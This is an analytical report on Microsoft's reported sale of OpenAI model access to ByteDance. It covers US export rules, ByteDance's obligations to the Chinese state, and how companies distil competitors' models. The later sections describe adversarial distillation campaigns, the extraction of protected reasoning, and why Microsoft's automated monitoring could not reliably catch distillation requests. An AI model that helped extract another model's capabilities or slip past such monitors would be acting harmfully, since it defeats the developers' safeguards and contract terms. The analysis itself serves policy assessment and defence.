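The contract could also cover more than model access, since OpenAI's models reportedly account for only most of the $500 million. If Microsoft rents AI chips in Singapore to ByteDance, the November rule clearly applies once the volume passes the threshold. Azure also offers reserved capacity, which guarantees a customer a fixed amount of computing for running a model, and fine-tuning, in which a customer further trains an existing model on its own examples. Both are closer to rented computing than ordinary requests are. An assessor should ask Microsoft whether ByteDance rents chips or buys either of these services.

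### Restricted-party lists

Even when the general rules allow a sale, the US government can block it by putting the buyer on a restricted list. ByteDance does not seem to be on one. Press accounts of the November talks do not say that it is, and neither did Moolenaar, who had good reason to mention it. This evidence is indirect, and the lists change often. Before signing, Microsoft would have to search them for ByteDance and for any subsidiary that is the actual customer.

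The consequences of a listing differ so much that the word "blacklisted" tells an assessor very little.

| List | Agency | What a listing restricts | Effect on model access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce | Supplying the company with goods, software or technology under US export rules without a licence | Probably none by itself, if hosted software is still not an export |
| Specially Designated Nationals List | Treasury | Almost all dealings between Americans and the company, including services | Would stop the sale |
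| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List | Treasury | American investment in the company's publicly traded securities | None |
| Chinese military companies list | Defense | The Pentagon's own contracts with the company | None directly |

The Defense Department's list did not stop OpenAI and Google from lawfully serving subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Adding ByteDance to that list would embarrass Microsoft, which sells to the Pentagon, but would not make the sale illegal. Even adding ByteDance to the Entity List might not make it illegal. Only the Treasury's sanctions list would clearly end ByteDance's access to OpenAI's models, and it would also end nearly all of ByteDance's other business with Americans.

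### The actions against Anthropic and OpenAI

Microsoft could pass every published test and still lose the right to sell a model. *Brad Smith* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export-control law in June 2026 to pull two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The department cited cybersecurity. A few weeks later, the administration urged OpenAI to postpone the general release of its GPT-5.6 models, and at first only government-vetted partners could use them. Both restrictions had eased by 9 July, when Fable 5 was available again and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6 to the public.

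It is not clear which provision Commerce used against Anthropic. The regulations still included the control on weights in June, but the government had said a year earlier that it would not enforce that control. BIS may instead have written to the company. It can impose a licence requirement on a single exporter by letter, as it did in 2022 when it restricted Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China. Stan describes pressure on OpenAI but does not mention an order.

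Microsoft's Brad Smith objected to this way of governing. "What we really have right now is regulation without transparent or complete rules," he told Fortune in July, adding that businesses can't plan without rules. He thought the government had been right to act on its concern about Fable 5 and criticised only the tool it chose. Microsoft profits from selling models, so it would naturally prefer predictable rules. But the objection is fair, because a seller who had read every regulation in May 2026 could not have foreseen that Commerce would withdraw a model worldwide in June.

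The November rule addresses part of the complaint because it has a published text and a numerical threshold, and anyone can comment on it until 19 January 2027. However, BIS put it into effect before receiving any comments, and announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this had never happened with a BIS rule before.

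The June actions matter to the ByteDance sale mainly as precedents. Both affected customers in general, and neither was about distillation or a Chinese buyer. But they suggest that the administration could stop the sale quickly, by letter or persuasion, without waiting for a new regulation. No such step against the sale was publicly known by 6 December.

### Bills on remote access and distillation

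The November rule works through chips partly because BIS's power to regulate a cloud service directly is doubtful. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS that power by extending export-control law to the use of controlled items over a network. The House passed it in January 2026. On 4 December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed it as pending, along with the MATCH Act, a bill about chipmaking equipment.

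The Remote Access Security Act would not by itself forbid Microsoft's sale if it became law. BIS would still have to write a rule and decide whether a company that queries a model is using the chip that runs it. The bill would make such a rule much harder to challenge in court.

Restricting distillation would need a different kind of law. The November rule and the remote access bill both concern who may use American computing, but a customer who distils a model may use very little of it, because it trains its own model on the answers using its own chips. Nanos and colleagues did not name a distillation bill among the legislation they expected. For now, Microsoft's terms of service are the main legal limit on what ByteDance may do with the answers it buys, and Microsoft is responsible for enforcing them.

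## Assessing ByteDance as a customer

US law probably allows Microsoft to sell ByteDance access to OpenAI's models, so much depends on what sort of customer ByteDance is. Moolenaar said the company works "hand-in-hand" with the Chinese Communist Party. He could have meant that the state owns part of ByteDance, that the Party has an organisation inside it, that Chinese law requires it to help the state, or that it has already done so.

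Most of the public evidence comes from the court case over the 2024 law that forced ByteDance to divest TikTok's US business. The US government was trying to show what ByteDance might do with a video app and its users' data, so an assessor has to work out separately what that evidence implies for AI models that ByteDance buys.

### State ownership

The parent company, ByteDance Ltd., is a Cayman Islands company that works mainly from offices in China. According to TikTok's *TTI v. Garland Petitioners Emergency Motion for Injunction* (2024), global institutional investors own most of it, and the Chinese government has no direct or indirect stake in it.

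That answer covers only the parent company. Press reports in 2021 said that a company backed by Chinese state bodies had bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and could name one of its three directors. TikTok has said that ByteDance needed the arrangement to get a news licence for its apps in China. That answer and the press reports can both be true, since a shareholder in a subsidiary need not own any of the parent.

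The board seat matters more than the 1% stake, which is worth little as an investment. The seat lets a state appointee see the subsidiary's plans and object to them, although the other two directors can outvote the appointee. Whether the seat matters for the OpenAI models depends on which ByteDance company buys them. If a subsidiary in Singapore signs the contract with Microsoft, the Chinese board may never discuss it. Microsoft knows which company it is contracting with and could tell the Select Committee.

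### The Party committee

As of 2022, ByteDance's chief editor headed the company's Communist Party committee, which included at least 138 employees at the Beijing office, some of them senior managers. Casey Blackburn, an assistant director of national intelligence, gave these details in a sworn declaration of July 2024, reprinted with redactions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024).

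Chinese law requires a Party committee in domestic companies and in many foreign companies operating in China, as Blackburn acknowledged, so having one does not distinguish ByteDance. Chinese officials say the committees serve mainly a social function. Blackburn disagreed, because since 2020 some committees in private firms have pushed to put Party members on boards and have influenced hiring. Blackburn does not say in the public part of the declaration that ByteDance's committee did either.

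The Party can use the committee to make its wishes known to people who run the company. The chief editor led the committee, which suggests an interest in what ByteDance publishes. Nothing in the declaration indicates that the committee had a say in which software the engineers bought.

### Duties under Chinese law

The duty to help the state is easier to document because the laws are public. David Newman, then the second-ranking official in the Justice Department's National Security Division, listed five of these laws in another declaration from the U.S. Supreme Court appendix.

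| Law | In force since | What it requires of a company, according to Newman |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Espionage Law | 2014, amended in 2023 | Support security officers, who may inspect its electronic devices |
| National Security Law | 2015 | Help the authorities protect national security, which the law defines very broadly |
| Anti-Terrorism Law | 2016 | Assist terrorism investigations |
| Cybersecurity Law | 2017 | Store data in China, cooperate with investigations and give the authorities full access to data |
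| National Intelligence Law | 2017 | Share information with the state, whose intelligence agencies may also entrust it with tasks |

All five also forbid companies from revealing that the government has asked for help. ByteDance's silence about such requests is therefore not evidence that it hasn't received any, and a denial would be hard to check.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the divestment law and accepted that ByteDance must "assist or cooperate" with Chinese intelligence work. The companies had argued that China was "unlikely" to compel TikTok to hand over user data, because China had more effective ways to get it. The Court deferred to Congress, which it thought could reasonably infer that China might compel TikTok to do so even if it had not yet. The Court did not decide whether ByteDance had ever handed anything over.

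The ruling applies poorly to the Microsoft sale. The justices were concerned with an app that collects data on 170 million Americans, and they stressed that their holding was narrow. When ByteDance uses a model on Azure, data flows the other way, from ByteDance to an American company.

The legal duties could still matter, because a Chinese intelligence agency could demand the answers from OpenAI's models that ByteDance has stored, have ByteDance's staff send questions for it, or ask for a ByteDance model improved by training on those answers. It could not get OpenAI's weights from ByteDance, which doesn't have them.

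ByteDance's argument about likelihood is somewhat persuasive here too. An agency that wanted to query an American model could open an account under a false name, as Chinese developers reportedly do, without involving a famous company. But a few thousand unusual requests would be hard to notice in the large volume from a ByteDance account. No public source reports that an agency has done either.

### What ByteDance has done for the state

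ByteDance's best-documented concession to the Chinese government came in April 2018. China's broadcasting regulator criticised vulgar content on two ByteDance apps, Toutiao and Neihan Duanzi, and temporarily ordered them out of app stores. ByteDance shut down Neihan Duanzi, and Zhang Yiming, its founder and then chief executive, apologised for failing to see that socialist values must guide technology. He promised to work more closely with official media and to increase the number of censors from 6,000 to 10,000.

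Newman and an FBI official, Kevin Vorndran, both cited this episode against ByteDance. It shows that the state can make the company change its products, at least in China. But the regulator acted because it disliked some of what ByteDance had been publishing, which suggests that the company was not a willing partner.

Evidence of cooperation outside China is more serious and harder to check. Blackburn wrote that intelligence reporting showed ByteDance and TikTok's global business censoring content abroad in response to Chinese demands, but the government redacted the examples. The U.S. Supreme Court decided the case without the classified evidence. The appeals court's December 2024 ruling noted that TikTok never squarely denied having manipulated content at China's direction. Blackburn said the government had no information that China had manipulated the American app, but believed that ByteDance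 would try to comply if asked.

Blackburn also cited a December 2023 study by the Network Contagion Research Institute, which counted posts under various hashtags on TikTok and Instagram. Based on the number of users, the researchers expected 1.5 to 2 times as many posts on Instagram, and they found roughly that ratio for pop culture. But Instagram had about 11 times as many posts under hashtags about the Uyghurs and about 37 times as many under those about Tibet. These counts don't show who caused the gaps. Instagram is several years older than TikTok and has had longer to collect posts, and the two apps have different users. The researchers said that soon after they published, TikTok removed the search function they had used, which made the result harder to test.

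ByteDance has also misused data for its own purposes. Vorndran cited a Forbes report that its employees had used IP addresses to track several journalists covering the company. This is relevant to whether ByteDance keeps its promises about sensitive systems, although it isn't an example of cooperation with the Party.

The Biden administration decided it could not rely on those promises. In August 2022, TikTok offered a security agreement under which the American company Oracle would store US users' data and inspect the app's code. Newman said officials rejected it partly because they could not verify compliance and partly because ByteDance lacked the "baseline trust" such agreements need. Microsoft is better placed in one respect, since it runs the models itself and doesn't have to inspect two billion lines of ByteDance's code. But it is as hard for Microsoft to observe what ByteDance does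 with the models' answers after they leave Azure as it was for the government to observe TikTok's data transfers.

Moolenaar's phrase "hand-in-hand" therefore goes further than the public evidence, because it implies that ByteDance and the Chinese state routinely pursue shared aims. ByteDance obeys the state at home, has obeyed it abroad if US intelligence is right, and would probably obey again.

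ByteDance's known cooperation with the Chinese authorities is almost all censorship. Language models are useful for this because they can sort huge numbers of posts by subject and opinion. ByteDance could use OpenAI's models, subject to Microsoft's terms, but it could also use its own. No public report describes it using purchased models for censorship.

### ByteDance's comments on US chip conditions

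In early December 2026, it emerged that ByteDance and Alibaba had proposed changes to the security conditions that the United States was drafting for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026).

Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, described the sequence in a closed interview on 2 December:

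1. Around early 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, sent Teter the proposed conditions.
2. Teter passed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, to help Kessler.
3. The companies sent back edits, which Teter combined into a single position.
4. At Kessler's request, Teter joined a call between US government agencies and presented that position.

The document is a press release from the committee's Republican majority, and it summarises this part of the interview without quoting Teter. Its heading says "Chinese Military Companies" helped write the conditions. That label fits Alibaba, which is on the Pentagon's list, but the release gives no basis for applying it to ByteDance.

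The press release does not describe the edits. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department adopted any of them, according to The News International's *Alibaba, ByteDance’s unexpected role in US Nvidia chip policy revealed* (2026), which relied on Reuters. The final conditions require the chips to be tested before export and limit Chinese purchases to half the volume that US customers buy. Chinese buyers must also have adequate security and keep the chips out of military use.

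A Commerce spokesperson defended the process, according to *媒体：阿里、字节曾向美方提供英伟达芯片销华条件修改意见* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The spokesperson said that the licensing authority always discusses proposed conditions directly with applicants and that the final conditions were detailed and strict. This doesn't quite answer the criticism, because Nvidia was the applicant and the committee objected to the part its Chinese customers played.

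ByteDance's part in the episode looks like ordinary lobbying, since it wanted to buy chips and commented on the terms when its supplier asked. Kessler's conduct was more surprising, if the summary is right, because an American official sought the views of the companies that the conditions were meant to restrain. The disclosure is evidence that ByteDance wanted H200s and could reach US officials through an American supplier, but it does not show that ByteDance was acting for the Party.

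The committee also said that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to sell H200s through two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix, which press reports had linked to smuggling. It did not say which companies asked. If ByteDance was one of them, that would be a stronger reason to distrust it than its edits are, so an assessor with access to the transcript should check.

### What ByteDance keeps of TikTok in the United States

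ByteDance finished separating TikTok's US app from its global business in January 2026. It kept 19.9% of the US operation and has disclosed few details of the deal, according to The News International's *TikTok chief security officer to testify before US House amid regulatory scrutiny* (2026).

The joint venture that took over is supposed to be independent and to handle data protection, algorithm security and content moderation, according to *The Information* (2026), Kommersant's Russian summary of reporting by the outlet of that name. But ByteDance's role is larger than its shareholding suggests. At the venture's launch, TikTok said that the global company's US entities would continue to manage advertising, e-commerce and marketing. According to press accounts of the deal, the venture would also license its recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and retrain it on American data.

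Some people say the separation is incomplete. Investors in TikTok's competitors sued over the deal in March 2026. In their *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), they asked to add a former US TikTok employee who, they say, has detailed information about a "deep and ongoing operational relationship" with ByteDance. These are allegations by people with money at stake. The Select Committee may learn more on 15 December, when TikTok representatives are due at a public round table. TikTok's US security chief, Will Farrell, had been expected to appear earlier in the year, but Kommersant reported that the company pulled out.

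TikTok was the reported buyer of OpenAI's models in early 2024, but nobody has reported who has paid for the American app's use of them since the separation. If the joint venture has its own contract with Microsoft, its purchases are not sales to ByteDance, and stopping the November deal would not affect them. If ByteDance also buys for the joint venture, part of the $500 million could pay for a service to American users.

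### ByteDance as an AI developer

ByteDance would be a major AI company even if it bought nothing from Microsoft. It develops the Doubao chatbot and the language models behind it, as well as the image generator Seedream and the video generator Seedance. It also sells its models to other businesses through its cloud service, Volcano Engine.

ByteDance has far more money for AI than it spends at Microsoft. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance had a preliminary plan for 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) of capital spending in 2026, with roughly half of it for AI processors. The plan may have changed since. ByteDance's reported $1 billion a year at Microsoft would be about 4% of the $23 billion, and the additional $500 million about 2%, even if ByteDance spent all of it in one year. ByteDance can afford AI without Microsoft, and buys OpenAI's models because it prefers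 them to its own for some jobs.

ByteDance has more trouble getting advanced chips than getting money. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the United States approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for shipment to Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report on data from the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The companies had asked for more than 3.4 million.

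The committee singled out four buyers on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies: Tencent with 150,000 chips, Alibaba with 75,000, Baidu with 43,000 and the carmaker BYD with 4,000. They account for about 31% of the approvals. The report does not name the buyers of the other 607,000, and ByteDance may well be among them.

An approval is only permission to ship, and Kessler told the committee in July that "very few" chips had gone to China. Reuters has since reported that several major Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, again without naming the companies. Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the chip to China. ByteDance also rents computing abroad, but the November rule has put that supply in doubt too, as the stalled loan for the Malaysian data centre showed.

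Access to OpenAI's models gives ByteDance a partial way around the chip shortage. Microsoft's computers would process the requests, which could free some of ByteDance's own chips for training. How many depends on whether ByteDance would otherwise have run the same requests on its own models, which outsiders don't know.

### How ByteDance uses the models it buys

Bloomberg Law's sources linked much of the spending to expansion abroad, and Yicai mentioned software development, but neither account is very precise. Bloomberg's sources were describing ByteDance together with Tencent and Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, so their description may fit some of the three better than others. Expansion abroad is a plausible explanation for ByteDance, since TikTok has more than a billion users worldwide and does not operate in China.

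Both accounts concern most of ByteDance's spending, and ByteDance spends so much that even a small share could be a large sum. If nine-tenths of $1 billion a year went on customer service and coding, $100 million would remain for other purposes. Neither account rules out that these include training Doubao on OpenAI's answers.

Microsoft's records could help clarify how ByteDance uses the models. The Microsoft teams that manage ByteDance as a customer are in Asia, according to Bloomberg Law. Microsoft should be able to break down ByteDance's usage by subsidiary, model and country. A large share from a coding tool would support Yicai's account. Large, steady volumes from the group that builds Doubao would be more worrying, although its engineers also write ordinary software. The Select Committee should ask for that breakdown before it accepts any general description of ByteDance's use.

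## Estimating what ByteDance could copy and whether safeguards would prevent it

ByteDance already buys enough answers from OpenAI's models to supply far more training material than the best-known distillation experiments used, and Microsoft's reported safeguards would probably not stop it from training on them. How much ByteDance would gain is less certain, because most of those experiments trained models much weaker than its own. Nobody has publicly shown that ByteDance distils OpenAI's models today, although it acknowledged in 2023 that it had used GPT-generated data while developing one of its own models.

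### How distillation works

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls the model that writes the answers the "teacher" and the model that trains on them the "student". The forum is an industry body that Microsoft and OpenAI helped to found. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

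Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at mathematics. The work goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers gather problems that the student often gets wrong, preferably ones with known answers.
2. They send the problems to the teacher and store its solutions. They may ask for several solutions to each problem.
3. They discard the bad solutions. One method in *Beyond the Answer* (2026), for example, accepts a solution only if its final answer matches the known one.
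4. They train the student to reproduce the remaining solutions one token at a time.
5. They test the student on new problems and go back to the first step for the subjects where it is still weak.

In step 4, the student takes the problem and the solution so far as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the sum of −log *p* over all tokens in the solution, where *p* is the probability the student assigned to the token the teacher generated. A token with a probability of 5% adds about 3.0 to the sum, and raising its probability to 50% reduces that to about 0.7.

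A better teacher model does not always produce better training material. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) explains that if the teacher reasons in a very different style from the student model, small deviations build up over a long solution until the student is in a situation that was not in its training. The researchers therefore had the teacher write several solutions and used the student's probabilities to choose among them. A company with billions of stored answers would also find some of them much more useful than others.

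### What a paying Azure customer can see

A student model can learn from the teacher model's final answers, the reasoning the teacher writes before answering, or the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token.

| Material | Example | Can an Azure customer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | A corrected piece of code with a short explanation | Yes |
| Written reasoning | The model's notes as it tries and rejects several fixes | At most a summary, for OpenAI's reasoning models |
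| Output probabilities | 60% for one next token, 30% for another | Generally not for reasoning models; some older models list a few of the likeliest tokens |

In distillation, a student model learns the most per token from the teacher model's output probabilities, because they also show how likely the teacher was to produce other tokens. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues used them in the 2015 paper that popularized distillation. OpenAI withholds these probabilities for its reasoning models and also hides the reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls the hidden text "protected reasoning" and describes it as the model's internal record of working through a task.

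Training on another model's reasoning matters a great deal in small experiments. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) trained three small "student" models on either a teacher model's full reasoning or its final answers alone. They then tested the students on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The numbers are the percentages of problems each student solved.

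| Student | GSM8K, full reasoning | GSM8K, answers only | MATH, full reasoning | MATH, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7 | 5.2 | 15.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9 | 6.1 | 44.2 | 10.4 |

Hidden reasoning gives less protection on Azure than it did in the experiment. There, a final answer could be a bare number, so the students learned to guess a result without working it out. Azure customers see the model's full reply, which usually includes the main steps for a mathematics problem and includes the finished code for a coding task. If ByteDance wanted to teach Doubao to write code, the visible replies would contain most of what it needed.

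### What the experiments found

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a teacher model's ability a smaller student model acquires. The teacher, with 7 billion weights, solved 87% of the GSM8K problems, and a student with 3 billion weights solved 57% after training on the teacher's full reasoning. On the harder MATH problems, the teacher solved 62% and the student only 15%.

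Developers can also teach a model to reason through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base models and mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning beat distillation in almost every case. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone, though the researchers only had enough computing power to test this combination on models with up to 3 billion weights.

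They explain the result by counting how many problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. Distillation raised that number more than reinforcement learning did, because it taught the student approaches it would rarely have tried by itself. Reinforcement learning then made the student choose the successful approaches more reliably. A serious developer would therefore probably use a competitor's answers as a starting point and continue with its own training. ByteDance has the staff and computing power for both.

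The DeepSeek-R1 paper, by Daya Guo and colleagues (2025), reported a different result with larger models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained two copies of a Qwen base model with 32 billion weights. It trained the first by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps and the second on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, its own much larger reasoning model. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, the first copy solved 47.0% of the problems and the second, distilled from R1, solved 72.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, they scored 40.2% and 57.2%.

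The choice of teacher probably explains much of the disagreement. Javaheri and colleagues distilled most of their students from a model with 14 billion weights, which was not far ahead of the larger students. R1 had 671 billion weights and was one of the best reasoning models of its time. Distillation helps most when the teacher is well ahead, so ByteDance's gain would depend on how far OpenAI's models are ahead of Doubao in the skill it wants to copy.

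A student model may not need many examples. For *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected about 59,000 questions, chose 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written, and had a Google Gemini model supply the reasoning and answers. Training a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, only one more problem out of 30. Training on a random 1,000 gave 36.7%, so careful selection mattered more than quantity.

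The s1 result also suggests a limit, because a thousand solutions cannot teach a model mathematics. The Qwen model had already learned mathematics from a huge amount of earlier training, and the examples taught it to reason at length before answering. R1 likewise taught a strong base model.

Distillation is worse at transferring broad knowledge. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. The models impressed human raters at first because they had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style. But they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on factual and other tasks that the training examples did not cover well. A developer can distil a skill that it can describe in prompts and check automatically, such as repairing code, but it would need a vast number of answers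 to copy everything a model knows.

These experiments show that the method works and can be cheap. But none used a student model as capable as ByteDance's best, so they do not measure how much GPT's answers would improve Doubao.

### The alleged cases

American companies have accused several Chinese developers of distilling their models on a large scale. According to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have named the developers, while Google has reported similar activity without naming anyone. Outsiders have had to rely mostly on the accusers' word, because the accusers hold the account records.

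OpenAI accused DeepSeek, in a memo to US lawmakers on 12 February 2026, of trying to "free-ride" on its models and those of other American developers. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI had observed activity by accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. DeepSeek had faced similar accusations in 2025, after it released R1. DeepSeek's researchers responded that R1 had not learned by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models, though its base model may have been trained on AI-written text already on the web.

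Later in February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of trying to copy abilities from its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude across the three. The abilities they sought included computer vision, multi-step reasoning and coding, according to Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. Anthropic's count is more specific than most of the public evidence, but it does not show how much the exchanges improved anyone's model.

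Razdan (2026) notes in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that the US government accused Moonshot in July of improperly using Anthropic's models. This accusation would carry more weight than Anthropic's if officials had independent evidence, so an assessor with access to those officials should ask what the accusation was based on.

On 30 September, OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). It said it had disrupted a coordinated campaign, first observed in early July, to extract its models' protected reasoning. But OpenAI offered no hard evidence of the link to Moonshot (CyberScoop, 2026, *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*).

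A month later, The Information's *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, citing people with direct knowledge. Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) identifies the models as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had not commented by the next day, according to the Thai news site RYT9. Publicly available technical evidence did not verify the allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026).

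If the October report is right, it provides some of the evidence that the experiments didn't. OpenAI released Astra in early September, and DeepSeek launched its upgraded model on 17 October. Two developers with strong models of their own apparently found Astra's answers worth using, and at least one of them used those answers to build a product within about six weeks of Astra's release.

None of these accusations is against ByteDance, and The Information's November story contains no accusation against it either, according to The Next Web's summary, *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports*.

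An older case did involve ByteDance, as well as Microsoft. In December 2023, Alex Heath of The Verge reported in *ByteDance is secretly using OpenAI's tech to build a competitor* that ByteDance had used OpenAI's models in nearly every phase of developing its own language model. He cited internal ByteDance documents and wrote that the company accessed the models through Microsoft. ByteDance replied that it had used GPT-generated data to annotate its model early in the project and had removed that data from its training set around mid-2023. It also said that Microsoft had licensed it to use GPT and that it used GPT to power products outside China. OpenAI described ByteDance's use of its OpenAI account as minimal but suspended the account while it investigated.

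This is better evidence about ByteDance than anything DeepSeek or Moonshot may have done, because it rests on documents and a partial admission. But it is three years old. ByteDance's models have improved a lot since then, so the company needs GPT's help less, and it may have followed its own ban on GPT-generated data ever since.

OpenAI's complaints to Microsoft are more recent but vaguer. People told Bloomberg that by June 2026 OpenAI had at times complained privately to Microsoft that it was not doing enough to stop Chinese companies from copying OpenAI's models. In November The Information reported further complaints in recent months. Two newsrooms with their own sources support the claim that OpenAI complained, but neither reported that OpenAI had named ByteDance or given Microsoft proof.

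OpenAI may not have direct proof of any distillation. Microsoft has told Azure customers in its documentation that OpenAI cannot see their prompts or the models' answers. If that applies to ByteDance, only Microsoft could check the requests, and OpenAI would have to infer distillation from other signs, such as a Chinese model whose answers are suspiciously similar to GPT's.

### How much training material $500 million would buy

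At an illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens, $500 million buys 50 trillion tokens. If ByteDance used 1% of them for distillation, it would have 500 billion tokens of training material.

If each example was 10,000 tokens long, which is a generous assumption, DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would total 8 billion tokens and the 1,000 examples in the s1 study would total 10 million. One per cent of ByteDance's purchase would be about 60 times the size of DeepSeek's dataset and 50,000 times the size of the s1 dataset. It would also be about three times the size of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted, if those were the same length.

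Azure's prices vary by model, and a customer as large as ByteDance can probably negotiate a discount. The calculation can allow for this by using a wide range of prices. OpenAI's list price for GPT-5 at its launch in August 2025 was $10 per million output tokens, the same as the illustrative figure. GPT-4.5, an unusually expensive model from earlier that year, cost $150.

| Price per million output tokens | Tokens for $500 million | 1% of those tokens | Cost of a dataset as large as DeepSeek's |
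|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 50 trillion | 500 billion | $80,000 |
| $30 | 17 trillion | 167 billion | $240,000 |
| $150 | 3.3 trillion | 33 billion | $1.2 million |

Even at $150 per million tokens, 1% of the purchase would be about four times the size of DeepSeek's dataset. Azure prices would have to be many times higher than they are now to change the conclusion. An assessor can calculate the exact number of tokens, in millions, by dividing $500 million by the price per million tokens in ByteDance's contract.

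The totals are too high because they ignore what customers pay for the tokens in their questions and for hidden reasoning. Questions can be a large part of the bill in software development, where one question may include thousands of lines of code. If nine-tenths of the output tokens were hidden, a visible dataset as large as DeepSeek's would cost $800,000 at the $10 price, which is still less than 0.2% of $500 million.

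ByteDance therefore does not need the new deal to distil OpenAI's models. Its existing spending of about $1 billion a year would pay for a DeepSeek-sized dataset many times over. The extra $500 million would matter more if ByteDance wanted to copy a very broad range of skills, or have GPT grade Doubao's attempts during reinforcement learning, which can take far more tokens than writing examples does.

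### Contract terms

Microsoft's standard terms, like OpenAI's, forbid customers from using the models' answers to develop competing AI. ByteDance's contract is confidential and could be stricter or looser.

The rule is clear about the central case, training Doubao on GPT's answers, but other uses are harder to classify. ByteDance's programmers might ask GPT to repair the software that trains Doubao or to find Doubao's mistakes. Both would help a competing product, but the programmers would do much the same work for TikTok. Lü reported that Microsoft believes software development is among ByteDance's main uses, so this uncertainty could affect a large part of the business.

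A contract also works only if someone wants to enforce it, and Microsoft has less reason to do so than OpenAI. OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account in December 2023, yet TikTok was still buying OpenAI's models from Microsoft the following March. Microsoft may have investigated and accepted ByteDance's explanation, but it evidently did not end the relationship.

ByteDance still has a reason to obey, because it uses GPT in its business abroad, and a proven breach could end its access and damage its position in Washington. If DeepSeek and Moonshot did what they are accused of, they had less to lose.

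### Automated monitoring and the limit to established companies

Microsoft uses automated monitoring to help prevent customers from building competing products with its models, according to Bloomberg. People familiar with the process said Microsoft does not monitor customers in China more closely than others. Bloomberg also reported that it is impossible to completely prevent customers from using the models this way, including by generating training data with OpenAI's models.

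For example, suppose ByteDance sends a billion requests and a million of them are for distillation, slightly more than DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. A monitor that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 900,000 correct alarms and about 10 million false ones. Microsoft's staff could not check them all, and a coding question written for distillation may be identical to one from a programmer who needs the answer. These error rates are invented because Microsoft has published none for its own system.

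Monitoring works better when it examines many requests together, because a distillation project may run steadily through thousands of unrelated problems, while a programmer's questions follow the day's work. Javaheri and colleagues also suggest that defences applied to batches of requests could be more effective than those that protect each answer separately. Microsoft is well placed to use this approach because it knows which account sent each request. The lack of extra monitoring for Chinese customers is therefore a choice Microsoft could change, although it could not change the limit on what monitoring can achieve.

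According to its documentation, Microsoft has also let approved customers opt out of having their prompts stored for human review, an option meant for companies with confidential data. An assessor should ask whether ByteDance has this exemption. If it does, Microsoft may have few records to help it investigate a complaint by OpenAI.

Microsoft's policy of selling only to established companies in China means that it knows its customers and can hold them to a contract. No one has reported that the policy was meant to prevent distillation, and it still allows sales to the companies best able to distil a model. All the Chinese customers that Bloomberg named, including ByteDance, Tencent and Meituan, train their own AI models.

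### Hidden reasoning and altered answers

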